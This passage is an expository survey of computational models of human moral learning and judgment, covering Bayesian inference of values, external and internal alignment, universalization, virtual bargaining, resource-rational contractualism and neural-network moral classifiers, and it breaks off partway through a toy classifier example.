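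Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a simulated society of 20 people, who belonged to two groups and each had one relative. The learner mostly saw the choices of its own relative and group. In some choices, a person could accept a loss to give somebody else a larger benefit. In others, the person decided which of two people would benefit. The learner's estimates became steadily more accurate as the number of observed choices rose from 500 to 1,000 and then 2,000. It quickly inferred the values of its own group and which people belonged to the cooperative community. Its estimates of the other group's values remained uncertain, and it was slower and less accurate at identifying pairs of people with a reciprocal relationship, because there were few such pairs.

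This shows that the inference is possible under generous conditions. Even 500 choices amount to 25 for each member of the society. The simulated people were quite consistent, with β at 5. At that setting, a single act of help would make Nadia more than 99 percent sure that Tom was impartial. The learner also knew exactly how much everyone would gain or lose from each option, whereas a child who sees a man hurry past a stranger doesn't know whether he is callous or late for an operation.

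The 2017 simulations included no human participants, although Kleiman-Weiner and others later fitted a similar hierarchical model to answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) tested whether people infer in this way how much an individual values others. Its 83 participants watched four programmed characters choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another player, and then predicted each character's choices. One character valued both payoffs equally, one cared only about its own, one wanted more for itself and less for the other, and one wanted less for itself. A single choice rarely identified a character, because two or three of them often chose the same option.

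Stanley and colleagues scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the participants' answers. A Bayesian model that treated the values of self and other as points on a continuous scale had a loss of 5,811, compared with 12,058 for a model that remembered only the last choice and 10,684 for one that never learned. Those two models did worse than chance, since 83 people made 160 predictions each, and giving each option a probability of one half would produce a loss of only about 9,200. The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models that sort people into a few fixed types. The best of these had a loss of about 8,470, which makes it a stronger comparison. The Bayesian model's loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 65 percent for the answer that a participant actually gave. People evidently combine what they have seen over time into a graded picture of someone's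 motives, but the model leaves much of their behavior unexplained. The experiment had no families or groups, so it did not test the hierarchical part of the 2017 model.

In a second experiment, 73 students made such choices themselves and predicted one another's. Most gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. On Tom's scale, this is a welfare weight of roughly 0.26, between the parochial 0.1 and the impartial 0.8. Participants also disliked inequality for its own sake, and disliked being ahead more than being behind. The 2017 utility function has no term for inequality, so a learner who uses it will misread some people. If Tom gives money to a poorer man because the gap between them bothers him, Nadia will conclude that he values the man's welfare more than he does. Stanley and colleagues point out more generally that any confusion of motives in the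 utility function carries over to what the learner infers.

### Taking on the values of people one cares about

Knowing what Tom values doesn't oblige Nadia to value it too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people have preferences about which values to hold, and that these guide learning. One of these preferences is to share the values of people one cares about, which they call external alignment. The learner chooses her weights w to make the following as large as possible:

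U_external(w) = −[sum over people i of α_i × (sum over principles p of (w_p − w_ip)²)]

Here α_i is the learner's current welfare weight for person i, and w_ip is the weight she thinks i puts on principle p. The squared differences penalize her for disagreeing with people, more heavily the more she values them. The solution is a weighted average. If Nadia gives her mother a welfare weight of 1 and a neighbor 0.25, and thinks they put 0.4 and 0.1 on the in-group, she will put (1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.34 on it.

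A child may start out attached only to her mother, and so take on only her mother's values. But if her mother cares about their in-group, the child begins to care about its members, and their values also enter the average. In the simulations, learners strongly attached to their caregiver ended up with nearly the same weights as the caregiver, while weakly attached learners ended up closer to their group's average.

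External alignment also explains punishment differently from theories in which a penalty simply makes an act less attractive. A reprimand is evidence of what the person giving it values. Nadia has reason to adopt those values if the reprimand comes from her mother, but much less reason if it comes from a passing stranger.

People can also form attachments to moral exemplars, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Mother Teresa. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced an impartial exemplar into a parochial society, values shifted within one generation, and shifted further when the exemplar reached 75 percent of learners instead of 25. The change kept growing only when later generations were also attached to the exemplar, as might happen when people retell a saint's life. Otherwise it stopped growing, and they note that it may eventually fade. A charismatic demagogue can narrow people's values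 in the same way.

The evidence for external alignment in people is thinner than the evidence for inference. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite *Moral alchemy* (Magid and Schulz, 2017), which studied what happens when a loved one cares about something that isn't a moral matter in itself. In one example, a child adores Pogs, the collectible disks of the 1990s. Nobody thinks Pogs matter morally, but most people would be appalled at a parent who snapped one in two in front of him. In two experiments, participants were more likely to expect outsiders to see a behavior as wrong, and rated it as more morally important, when a loved one cared about it more than they did. Magid and Schulz explicitly distinguish this from adopting a loved one's moral values. The parent doesn't come to value Pogs for their own sake. The results support the idea that people count the good of those they love as part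 of their own, but don't show whether people also copy their loved ones' principles.

External alignment averages the weights held by the people a learner values, and an average can't be higher than its highest input. If nobody she values puts a weight of more than 0.1 on all people, she won't either. External alignment can therefore spread an existing morality, but it can't explain how a parochial society becomes impartial without impartial exemplars.

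### Making principles fit attachments

To explain new values, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add internal alignment, a preference for principles that agree with one's feelings about particular people. They based it partly on an account by Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar of how people revise moral judgments that conflict with their reactions to similar cases. The learner now tries to maximize

U_internal(w) = −[sum over people i of (α_i − [sum of w_p × f_p(L, i) over the principles p])²]

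where L is the learner. The first term, α_i, is how much she values the person at present, with her feelings included. The second is how much her principles alone would tell her to value that person. If she has no special feelings about anyone, the two already agree and nothing changes.

Suppose Daniel puts a weight of 0.4 on his in-group and 0.1 on all people. He then values members of his group at 0.5 and the ten people he knows from another group at 0.1. He becomes close friends with one of the ten, and his feelings raise that man's welfare weight by 0.4, to 0.5. The only principle that covers his friend also covers the other nine, so the weight on all people that best fits the ten is their average, (0.5 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.14. The friendship has thus raised the weight his principles give the other nine from 0.1 to 0.14. His weight on the in-group falls to 0.36, since he values its members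 as much as before. If Daniel repeats the adjustment and his feelings again add 0.4 for his friend, another 0.04 moves from the in-group to all people each time. In the full model, external alignment can pull him back, because most of the people he values still have parochial principles.

The principle that gains weight depends on who the friend is. In the simulations, when the learner became attached to a member of its own group, weight moved from kin to the in-group. Attachment to an outsider who belonged to the cooperative community moved weight toward indirect reciprocity. When the learner became attached to someone outside both groups, whom Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a sinner, only the principle of valuing all people could accommodate the attachment. Their literary example is Huckleberry Finn, whose fondness for Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the racial morality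 he grew up with. A white reader who admires King could adopt King's impartial principles, but Huck broadens his own without an impartial teacher to copy.

Feelings can also narrow moral principles. When simulated learners with impartial values came to hate an outsider from the cooperative community, they shifted weight from all people to their in-group. When they hated someone in their own group, they ended up valuing only kin and people with whom they had a direct reciprocal relationship. A crime victim might respond this way to the criminal's whole group.

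The biggest difficulty for the model is that people easily tolerate conflicts between their attachments and their principles. For centuries, men loved their wives and daughters in societies that denied women basic rights, and this did not force them to change their principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognize the problem, and suggest that people may not notice a conflict, may have selfish reasons to ignore it, or may believe that those they love rightly occupy a different place in the moral order. They also describe ways to remove the conflict without changing principles. A father with hostile views of gay people who learns that his son is gay could count his son as an exception, or love him less. In the model, the father changes his principles because only the weights on principles can vary. To predict when attachments will change people's morality, the model would need an account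 of when people change their principles rather than make an exception or love someone less. The suggestion that they must experience the inconsistency repeatedly is only a start on such an account.

### Moral change over generations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then let their society of 20 run for many generations. At first, everyone put most weight on kin and the in-group. In each generation, new learners observed the previous one, inferred its values, and set their own using both kinds of alignment. Each learner was attached to a caregiver, and one, three or five of the 20 also became attached to someone else. There were no exemplars, so any consistent movement toward impartial values had to come from internal alignment.

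When people formed the new attachments at random, about half of these crossed the boundary between groups. The outcome depended heavily on how many people formed them:

| New attachments per generation | Formed at random | Formed in proportion to contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Very little change | Almost no change |
| 25 percent | Mostly impartial values after three generations | Impartial values overtook parochial ones after about ten generations |

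At 15 percent, random attachments produced a complete shift, but only after many generations. Change was slower when attachments followed contact, because people rarely met members of the other group. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change at any of the three rates.

The last result confirms that internal alignment drives the change in this model, but the researchers built in no other source of new values, so it does not show that alignment drives change in real societies. The contrast between random and contact-based attachments is more useful because it gives a testable prediction. Attitudes toward a minority should change faster where its members are spread through the majority's families and workplaces than where the two groups live apart. This fits the difference Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues want to explain, which is that attitudes toward women and gay people changed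 quickly while attitudes toward some races, religions and nationalities changed slowly. But women have always lived in the same families as men, so contact cannot explain why attitudes toward them changed when they did.

In another simulation, the society began with impartial values and kept them, even though people formed attachments mainly within their own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a moral ratchet. They explain that an impartial person already values the members of her own group, so loving one of them creates no inconsistency.

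The equation for internal alignment doesn't obviously support this explanation. Suppose Daniel values everyone at 0.5, with no special weight on his in-group, and then becomes fond of one of its ten members. If his feelings add 0.4 to that person's welfare weight, the best fit gives the in-group a weight of 0.04, which is the same size as the shift that friendship with an outsider produced in the other direction. Something else must produce the asymmetry. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define welfare weights as lying between 0 and 1, and that ceiling would leave little room for feelings to raise the value of someone whom the principles already value highly. External alignment may also contribute, since an impartial learner values everyone and so averages over a whole society of impartial people. In any case, impartial values resist narrowing only by affection. All the new attachments in this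 simulation were positive, and hatred did narrow impartial values in the earlier one.

### What the modelers supplied

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the six principles in these simulations, so the learner does not have to discover that kinship or group membership matters. The learner is also given who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, and it infers only the reciprocal relationships and the weights. Real groups overlap and change, and a child also has to learn which of them her society considers important. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that their particular equations are provisional, but they defend the general approach as a compromise in a passage about machines that might learn human values the same way. They argue that a learner with too little structure would learn slowly and generalize badly, while one with too much could not represent the variety of values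 people hold.

They also hold that the inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare is innate. Heyes sees a bias toward nativism here, and points to their comparison between learning moral weights and setting the parameters of an innate grammar, an idea they take from Chomsky. Some of the evidence they cite comes from experiments in which infants seemed to prefer characters who help others, but she reports that other laboratories found this preference in only 37 percent of their attempts. The mathematics doesn't settle the question, because a learner would infer the weights in the same way whether the six principles were present from birth or acquired earlier by some other process.

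Later work offers a possible origin for reciprocity, at least. Kleiman-Weiner's doctoral thesis, *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (2018), includes evolutionary simulations of cooperation and a chapter on the 2017 model. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea with an agent that values another's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other shares its utility function. If giving lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, the agent gives whenever it thinks the chance of a shared utility function is above one-third. It initially puts this chance at one half, so it starts by cooperating, then revises its belief based on what the other does. It also considers why the other acted. If Alice refuses to give to Bob after he has refused to give to her, he may infer that she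 is reciprocating, whereas an unprovoked refusal suggests that she is selfish.

In simulated evolution, these agents outcompete selfish agents and simple strategies such as repeating a choice that worked last time. They do this without being programmed with a separate principle of reciprocity for each kind of interaction. But they stop caring about anyone they judge to be unlike themselves, so the result does not explain why people value strangers and wrongdoers.

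Several parts of ordinary morality don't fit into the 2017 model. Its weights stay the same in every situation, but a mother who may favor her own child at home must treat all the children equally when she chaperones a school trip. The model doesn't include merit, so it can't represent the judgment that someone deserves more because she worked harder. It also measures every good on a single scale, though people often refuse to trade one good for another, for example when someone offers them money to betray a friend. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave this last problem for future work.

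Most importantly, the main model has no prohibitions. Its agents care only about how much welfare each person ends up with, so they must treat the switch and footbridge cases identically. Anyone who values the six people equally and bears no cost of her own will favor sacrificing one to save five in both. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the utility of an act that breaks a rule:

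U_i = R_i − δ_i × D_i(a)

D_i(a) is how seriously the act violates a rule that i cares about, and δ_i is how much such violations matter to her compared with outcomes. A large enough penalty on using someone as a means would stop her from pushing the man but still let her turn the trolley. But to apply it, she would have to know what the person acting intends, which nobody can see directly.

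## Judging by inferred intentions and imagined agreements

To judge a new case, a person may have to infer what an agent intends. Where no rule fits, or a rule seems to give the wrong answer, she may also ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act that way, or what the people affected would agree to. Tenenbaum, Kleiman-Weiner, Levine and others have built models of how people make these judgments.

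### Working out what someone intended

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, represented a decision as an influence diagram, a chart that links an agent's choices to their effects and those effects to the agent's utility. They assumed that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility. In the switch case, the agent's choice determines which track the trolley takes, and so who lives and who dies. If each life counts for 1, throwing the switch gains five lives and loses one.

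The agent foresees all of these effects but doesn't intend them all. To find the intended ones, the model deletes effects from the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. The agent intends the smallest set of effects whose deletion would change the plan. Without the man on the side track, she would still throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. Without the five, she would leave the switch alone, because throwing it would only kill the man, so she intends to save them. In the loop case, the trolley stops only if it hits the man. She would have no reason to act without the collision, but she would still act if he survived it, so she intends to hit him but not to kill him.

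An onlooker who doesn't know what the agent wants has to infer that as well. The model uses Bayes' rule:

P(D, N, I | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) / P(A)

Here A is the act, I is the intention, D is the agent's desires, and N is the norms he follows, such as valuing loved ones more than strangers. Suppose Hank turns a trolley away from one stranger and toward five. An onlooker initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Hank wants people dead. She thinks a murderous man would throw this switch 95 times in 100, and a well-meaning man would do it by mistake 5 times in 100. The probability that he meant to kill is then 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68 percent. If he had turned the trolley from five people toward one, the same assumptions would give less than 1 percent.

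The last step turns this into a verdict:

P(permissible) = 0.8 × F(1 − P(harm intended)) + 0.2 × G(lives saved − lives lost)

F and G are S-shaped curves that convert their inputs into numbers between 0 and 1. With the researchers' curves, an observer has about a 10 percent chance of permitting Hank's act when he turns the trolley toward five people, and an 86 percent chance when he turns it toward one.

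Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and their co-authors compared the model's predictions with the answers of 100 people, who read 11 versions of the switch case with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants found it less permissible for Hank to kill his brother than a stranger, and less permissible to save his brother the more people died as a result. When Hank saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97.

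However, every version used the same track layout, in which the deaths are side effects unless Hank wants them. The experiment therefore tested how people detect malice, and the researchers checked only the direction of the difference in the loop case. Their formula overstates the size of that difference. If Ned's plan to hit the man counts as a certain intention to harm, the formula gives a 16 percent chance that an observer permits it, but 56 percent of Hauser and colleagues' participants permitted it. The deletion test also gives the same result for the footbridge and the loop, because in both cases the agent needs the collision and not the death. Yet people judge the push much more harshly.

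### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many ordinary wrongs involve no intention to harm anyone. One person who doesn't vote, or who empties the change jar at a shop counter, makes little or no difference, but people still object, "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that people really do judge acts by asking this question, a method they call universalization. Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to be a dentist, since a society of nothing but dentists would collapse. They therefore think that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Being a dentist passes this test because everyone already feels free to become one and few want to.

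Their model compares total welfare, U, in two imagined worlds:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

In the first world, nobody does the act because everyone feels bound not to. In the second, the n people who would do it if they felt free all do it. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the verdict, and β is a general leaning toward forbidding or permitting.

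The main experiments used threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one problem, twenty people are fishing at a lake when a more powerful hook comes on sale. Up to two hooks would do no damage, but more than seven would wipe out the fish by the end of the summer. John wants to use one, and he knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to catch more but have decided against using the hook because they worry about the fish. John's hook does no harm in either version, and no rule forbids it, but 76 percent of participants found it acceptable for him to use it when the others weren't interested, and only 44 percent when they were.

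Perhaps people blamed John for taking advantage of his neighbors' restraint. When the researchers offered explanations of why his act was wrong, 56 percent of participants accepted that it was unfair, though 86 percent accepted that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it. In a second experiment, the neighbors avoided the hook because they were attached to traditional fishing, and they didn't know that it could endanger the fish. Fifty-one percent of participants accepted John's use of the hook when there was a threshold, and 93 percent did when there was none. Resentment of free riders doesn't easily explain this difference, because the neighbors held back for the same reason in both conditions. Some participants may have feared that the neighbors would change their minds, although the researchers excluded anyone who said they doubted the neighbors would refrain.

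A third experiment tested whose welfare people consider. John now ran a tour boat, so he would lose nothing if everyone adopted a harmful new motor oil and the fish died. People still condemned him more often when the fishermen wanted the oil too, which suggests that participants imagined the effects on everybody, not just on John.

But most people didn't universalize. When participants judged John's act with different numbers of interested people, 55 percent always permitted it and 18 percent never did. Only the other 27 percent changed their answers, mainly where the number of interested people crossed the threshold. Levine and colleagues don't claim that universalization is the main method of moral judgment. They report evidence of it in children, whereas Kohlberg thought it typically required training in philosophy.

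### What would the other person agree to?

Sometimes the person a rule protects would want it broken. A doctor may operate on an unconscious crash victim without consent because the victim would presumably give it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people settle such cases by virtual bargaining, or imagining a negotiation with the people affected and doing what they would agree to.

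In one study, participants read about a wealthy stranger who offers Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property, such as painting the house blue. Each of the 360 participants saw one offer, usually between $100 and $1 million, and judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated the least an owner would accept for each kind of damage. Participants were more likely to permit the damage when the offer was larger and when the estimated minimum was lower. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect. A rule that simply treats worse damage as a worse violation doesn't predict the effect of the offer.

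A utilitarian would produce the same pattern, though, and so would someone who thought Hank should act on a mild concern for his neighbor. The researchers therefore also asked how much of the money Hank owed the neighbor. Many people said half. Others named an amount close to what an owner would demand for the damage, or the whole offer if it was less than that. The bargaining model predicts all three answers.

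In a second experiment, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger whose name he had picked from the phone book. Hank had also read about Carol, whose house had been repainted by accident. If he cared only about strangers' welfare, he should have no reason to favor Steve over Carol. Of 163 participants, 42 percent said he should accept the offer and pay Steve, and about 10 percent said he should pay both. Nobody chose to pay Carol alone. Fewer than 2 percent wanted the money to go to charity, where it would probably have done the most good.

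A simple rule that people must pay for what they damage would also favor Steve. But that rule doesn't explain why a larger offer makes the damage more acceptable, or why anyone would owe half a million dollars for a coat of paint. Splitting a windfall equally is also a familiar norm, though, and a participant could apply it without imagining any negotiation.

Many participants kept to the property rule. In the first experiment, about 60 percent rejected every kind of damage they considered. This figure probably exaggerates their strictness, because someone who saw only an offer of $100 might refuse it on behalf of a neighbor who would want more. In the second experiment, where there was plenty of money to share, 42 percent still said Hank should turn the stranger away.

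Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied a more everyday rule, the one against cutting in line. They analyzed answers from 301 people, who each considered a series of reasons for cutting at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. A diner who has dropped his spoon can probably go straight to the counter for another. A customer who wants tap water usually can too, but one who wants a soda can't, even if serving him would take no longer, so the length of the delay can't be all that matters. For each scenario, participants also estimated the delay, the benefit to the person cutting, the harm to the line, and what would happen if people were always free to cut for that reason. The first three estimates can be used to weigh benefits against harms, while the last measures universalization. Awad and colleagues propose that people normally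 apply the rule quickly and use these slower kinds of reasoning to find exceptions, though they say more evidence is needed to establish that universalization is slow.

### Approximating an agreement

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, combines these methods into one theory. If everyone affected by a decision could meet, with unlimited time and information, they would look for an arrangement that benefited each of them. Since this is rarely practical, people use less demanding methods that come close to the same result. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and computation.

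To define what people would agree to, the theory borrows from the mathematician John Nash. The mutual benefit of an arrangement x is the product of everyone's gains:

B(x) = Δu_1(x) × Δu_2(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Δu_i(x) is how much better off person i would be under x than with no agreement. If two people each gain 4, the product is 16. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the product is only 9, although the total gain is larger (10 instead of 8). An arrangement that leaves somebody with no gain at all has a product of zero. (The formula is meant only for arrangements under which nobody loses, since two losses would also multiply to a positive number.)

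Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. A utilitarian would give all ten to the second person, for a total of $20, but the first would never agree to that. If the first person gets t tokens, the product of the two people's payoffs is t × 2(10 − t), which is largest when t is 5. This even split of the tokens totals only $15, but most people would probably think it fairer.

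The person who would do better without an agreement gets the larger share. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree, but if they don't, one gets $40 elsewhere and the other gets nothing. If the first person's share is x, the product of the two people's gains is (x − 40) × (100 − x). This is largest when x is 70, so the first person gets $70 and the other gets $30.

People can economize in two ways. They can imagine a negotiation, or reuse the result of an old one, instead of holding it. They can also settle something more general than a single case, such as a rule or how much each person's welfare should count. Together these give nine methods:

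| What people settle | Actual negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Reuse of earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Talking it over | Virtual bargaining | Following a precedent |
| How much each person counts | Complaining of neglect, for example | Predicting whether someone will feel undervalued | Applying familiar welfare weights |
| A rule | Debating a law, for example | Universalization | Following a known rule |

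The theory offers an explanation for the welfare weights in Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model and for why they change with the situation. A kindergarten teacher gives great weight to his pupils' needs in class but not when he visits his parents over the holidays, because he agreed to look after the children only at work.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which also tries the theory out on language models, give a formula for choosing among the methods. The best method m is the one that maximizes

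E[B(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

where x_m is the arrangement that the method produces, C is what it costs to use, and E means the expected value. Suppose two flatmates have to divide the housework. A rule of taking turns has an expected mutual benefit of 9 and a cost of 1, imagining what the other would accept has a benefit of 14 and a cost of 3, and talking has a benefit of 16 and a cost of 8. The net values are 8, 11 and 8, so each should imagine the bargain. If all the benefits were ten times as large and the costs stayed the same, they should talk. If the benefits were a fifth as large, they should take turns.

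The formula is technically difficult to apply because it needs a common scale for benefits and costs, which Nash's product alone does not provide. Measuring one flatmate's gains in units a tenth of the size makes every product ten times larger. This doesn't affect which division of the housework is best, and one attraction of Nash's product is that nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. But the costs are now ten times smaller relative to the products, so a different method may come out best.

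Even without exact numbers, the theory predicts that people will be more willing to set a rule aside when a case is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when they expect to gain personally from a new bargain. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people adopted broad rules, such as isolating completely, and later worked out exceptions, such as meeting a small fixed group of friends.

People should also be able to reason backwards from a rule to the interests behind it. Suppose a traveler reaches a village where anyone may draw freely from the near well, but only the sick and the pregnant may take more than one bucket a week from the distant one. She can guess that the distant well's water is scarce and better, perhaps cleaner. This is Bayesian inference again, with the villagers' agreement as the data. Someone who understands a rule's purpose can also see where to allow exceptions. A customer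 who received the wrong coffee may go back to the front of the line because he has already waited his turn, but a customer who is in a hurry may not.

### Whether people reason this way

The experiments found universalization in about a quarter to a third of participants, and agreement-based answers in roughly half of those who judged the case of Steve and Carol. Levine and colleagues can reply that the others were using a stored rule, which in their theory approximates bargaining with less effort. But if rules, welfare calculations and imagined negotiations all count as approximations to agreement, almost any verdict fits the theory unless it also predicts who will use which method. Hank's million-dollar offer is unusual and valuable, so the theory predicts that people would set the rule aside, but 42 percent did not. Perhaps they saw no reason to think hard about a story in which they had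 nothing to gain. Researchers could test this by giving people real money to divide and varying the amount.

In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, a commentary on the theory, Kardos argues that which process people use depends on their preferences among kinds of judgment and on the persistence of stored responses, as well as on computational capacity. If he is right, a person might keep following a rule even when she could easily work out a better arrangement.

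Imagined worlds can also be very hard to compute. *How do People Universalize?* gives the example of a world where people no longer respect queues. To picture it, one would have to work out how each person plans her moves while anticipating everyone else's, as they anticipate hers. The study therefore compares people's judgments with simplified versions of universalization. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to negotiation, using a probabilistic model. Such models make the theory more plausible as psychology, but the more they simplify the bargain, the harder it is to distinguish from an ordinary rule of thumb.

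Evolution may instead have given people intuitions that match the results of bargaining, so that they don't need to imagine a bargain. Jean-Baptiste André and others have defended a view of this kind. Levine and colleagues reply that evolution is slow and its products are rigid, while people can adapt quickly to new circumstances. Their stories about mysterious strangers give this reply some support, since nobody has a ready-made intuition about being paid to paint a neighbor's house. Still, people might reach the same answers by combining older intuitions about damage, compensation and fair shares.

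Agreement also doesn't explain the trolley verdicts by itself. In both the switch and footbridge cases, the man who would die has no reason to accept the bargain. If all six people had to agree before knowing their positions, each would have a five in six chance of surviving with the sacrifice and a one in six chance without it, so they should accept the sacrifice in both cases. The theory therefore needs a separate rule against harming people as a means, and a reason why bargainers would adopt it. For example, they might not want to live among people who are willing to push them off a bridge to save others.

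### Those who cannot bargain

People think that they owe infants a great deal, even though infants have nothing to offer and no way to refuse. Levine and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't explain parents' duties to their children, which they attribute to evolution. They also set aside wrongs without victims, such as consensual incest. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that there are more exceptions than they admit, including judgments about animals and people not yet born. He also thinks that Levine and colleagues overstate the failures of rival theories. They say, for instance, that property rights are hard to explain as a way of maximizing welfare, because taking something from one person and giving it to another would often do more good. But a consequentialist can answer that people are better off overall when they can rely on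 keeping what they have.

Exploitation raises a related problem. A worker with no other options may agree to a very low wage in terrible conditions, and both he and his employer are better off than without the agreement. Nash's formula even predicts that the weaker party will get less. Yet many people think the employer is doing wrong. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, add that the theory omits an earlier step, because people must find reliable partners before they can make a useful contract.

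Defenders of the theory have several possible replies. People may extend the treatment they owe to regular partners to others who resemble them. A shopkeeper, for example, may be as polite to a tourist as to his regular customers. People may also be generous to those who can give nothing in return because this shows others that they would make good partners. Levine and colleagues also suggest that people may sometimes imagine an agreement made behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows what position in society they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be the worker would want rules that protect him.

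The first two replies explain how concern for the powerless could arise, but they fit poorly with how people experience that concern. Someone who sends money to famine victims doesn't usually think she is making a mistake or advertising, and she wouldn't stop caring on learning that they could never repay her. The veil of ignorance does better, but it removes the differences in bargaining power that the theory uses elsewhere to explain why people care more about some than others. The theory would therefore have to predict when people bargain from their actual positions and when they imagine not knowing them. Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman acknowledge in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, their response to the commentaries, that the critics have helped to clarify the theory's limits, and they revise it.

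## Moral intuition as the product of a trained neural network

Each Bayesian model contains something a researcher wrote down, such as a set of candidate rules or a list of six kinds of relationship. Some philosophers think that moral knowledge may contain no such rules or lists. A woman can recognize her aunt in a crowd without being able to say how her aunt's face differs from the others. On this view, she recognizes cruelty in much the same way, and her knowledge lies in the strengths of a vast number of connections in her brain, which experience has adjusted.

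### Moral prototypes

Churchland (1998), in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, applied this idea to moral knowledge, drawing on about a decade of research with artificial networks. In a network that sorts photographs of faces, each photograph produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units, which lie between input and output. With 80 hidden units, the pattern is a list of 80 numbers, or a point in a space with 80 dimensions. Training moves the points for photographs in the same category closer together and moves those for different categories apart. The average of a category's points is its prototype, and the network tends to classify a new face by the nearest prototype. Churchland thinks people learn categories such as betrayal and kindness this way, from many examples.

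On this account, people who argue about morality are often trying to get each other to match a case to a different prototype. In a dispute about abortion, one person compares the early fetus to a mindless clump of cells and the other to a defenseless person. Each is trying to get the other to see the fetus as similar to something whose moral status they already agree on, rather than deducing a conclusion from a rule.

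In a later paper, *Rules*, Churchland gives three reasons to doubt that morality consists of rules. Social animals know how to behave in their groups but have no language in which to state a rule. Nobody can write down rules that would turn a reader into a skilled pianist or basketball player. And a brain could not search through countless rules quickly enough to find the relevant ones as events unfold. These are good arguments against the view that morality consists of rules people consult consciously, but they are weaker against Mikhail or Nichols, who think that people follow many moral rules without being able to state them.

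### Jack, Jill and the hidden units

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the suspicion of moral principles back to Aristotle, who wrote that "judgment depends on perception". The best-known modern defender of this suspicion, Jonathan Dancy, is a particularist, meaning he thinks people can tell right from wrong without any general principles. He suggested that neural networks might show how people learn to do this.

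The philosopher Marcello Guarini built neural networks that classified actions as morally permissible or impermissible. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an early one, which learned from 22 cases. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible in a case where innocent lives were saved, but impermissible in one where he made a lot of money.

In 2013 Guarini described a larger version, with 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network received each case one phrase at a time, starting with who acted, then whether that person killed the other or allowed them to die, and then motives and consequences. After each phrase it copied the state of its 24 hidden units into a working memory, so it could combine the phrase with what came next. Training pushed the output toward 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

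Some of the cases came from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers connect a woman to a violinist, who will die unless he uses her kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks the woman may disconnect herself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die as permissible, but killing as impermissible, when people do it to free themselves from a burden others have imposed on them. The network applied this distinction correctly to all 66 test cases that involved such a burden.

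Guarini measured how far one case of killing to escape a burden lay from the permissible and impermissible cases in the network's hidden units, using a distance measure that accounts for the shape of each cluster. The case was closer to the permissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. This is the similarity that Thomson wanted her readers to notice. The training examples didn't specify which cases were alike, just as adults don't give children detailed lessons in moral similarity. The network developed a way of grouping similar cases as a by-product of learning the verdicts.

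But Guarini doesn't think the network supports Dancy. When he tested it on a killing with no motive or consequence, it output "impermissible". When he replaced the killing with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, it output "permissible". Killing seems to count against an act and escaping a burden in its favor, though by amounts that can vary. Guarini calls these contributory standards and says they are implicit in the network's weights. He had already argued in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that Dancy's view has trouble explaining why similarity comes in degrees. So a network trained without explicit principles can still learn something that works much like them.

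Guarini also made the network's task much easier by choosing the phrases and giving it "kills" and "allows to die" as separate inputs. A child who sees a man stand on a riverbank while another drowns has to work out for herself which description fits.

### What one lesson changes

A classifier much smaller than Guarini's shows how training works. It has two inputs. One, x_harm, is 1 if an act injures somebody and 0 if it doesn't. The other, x_consent, is 1 if the person affected has agreed to the act. The classifier computes

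z = b + w_harm × x_harm + w_consent × x_consent

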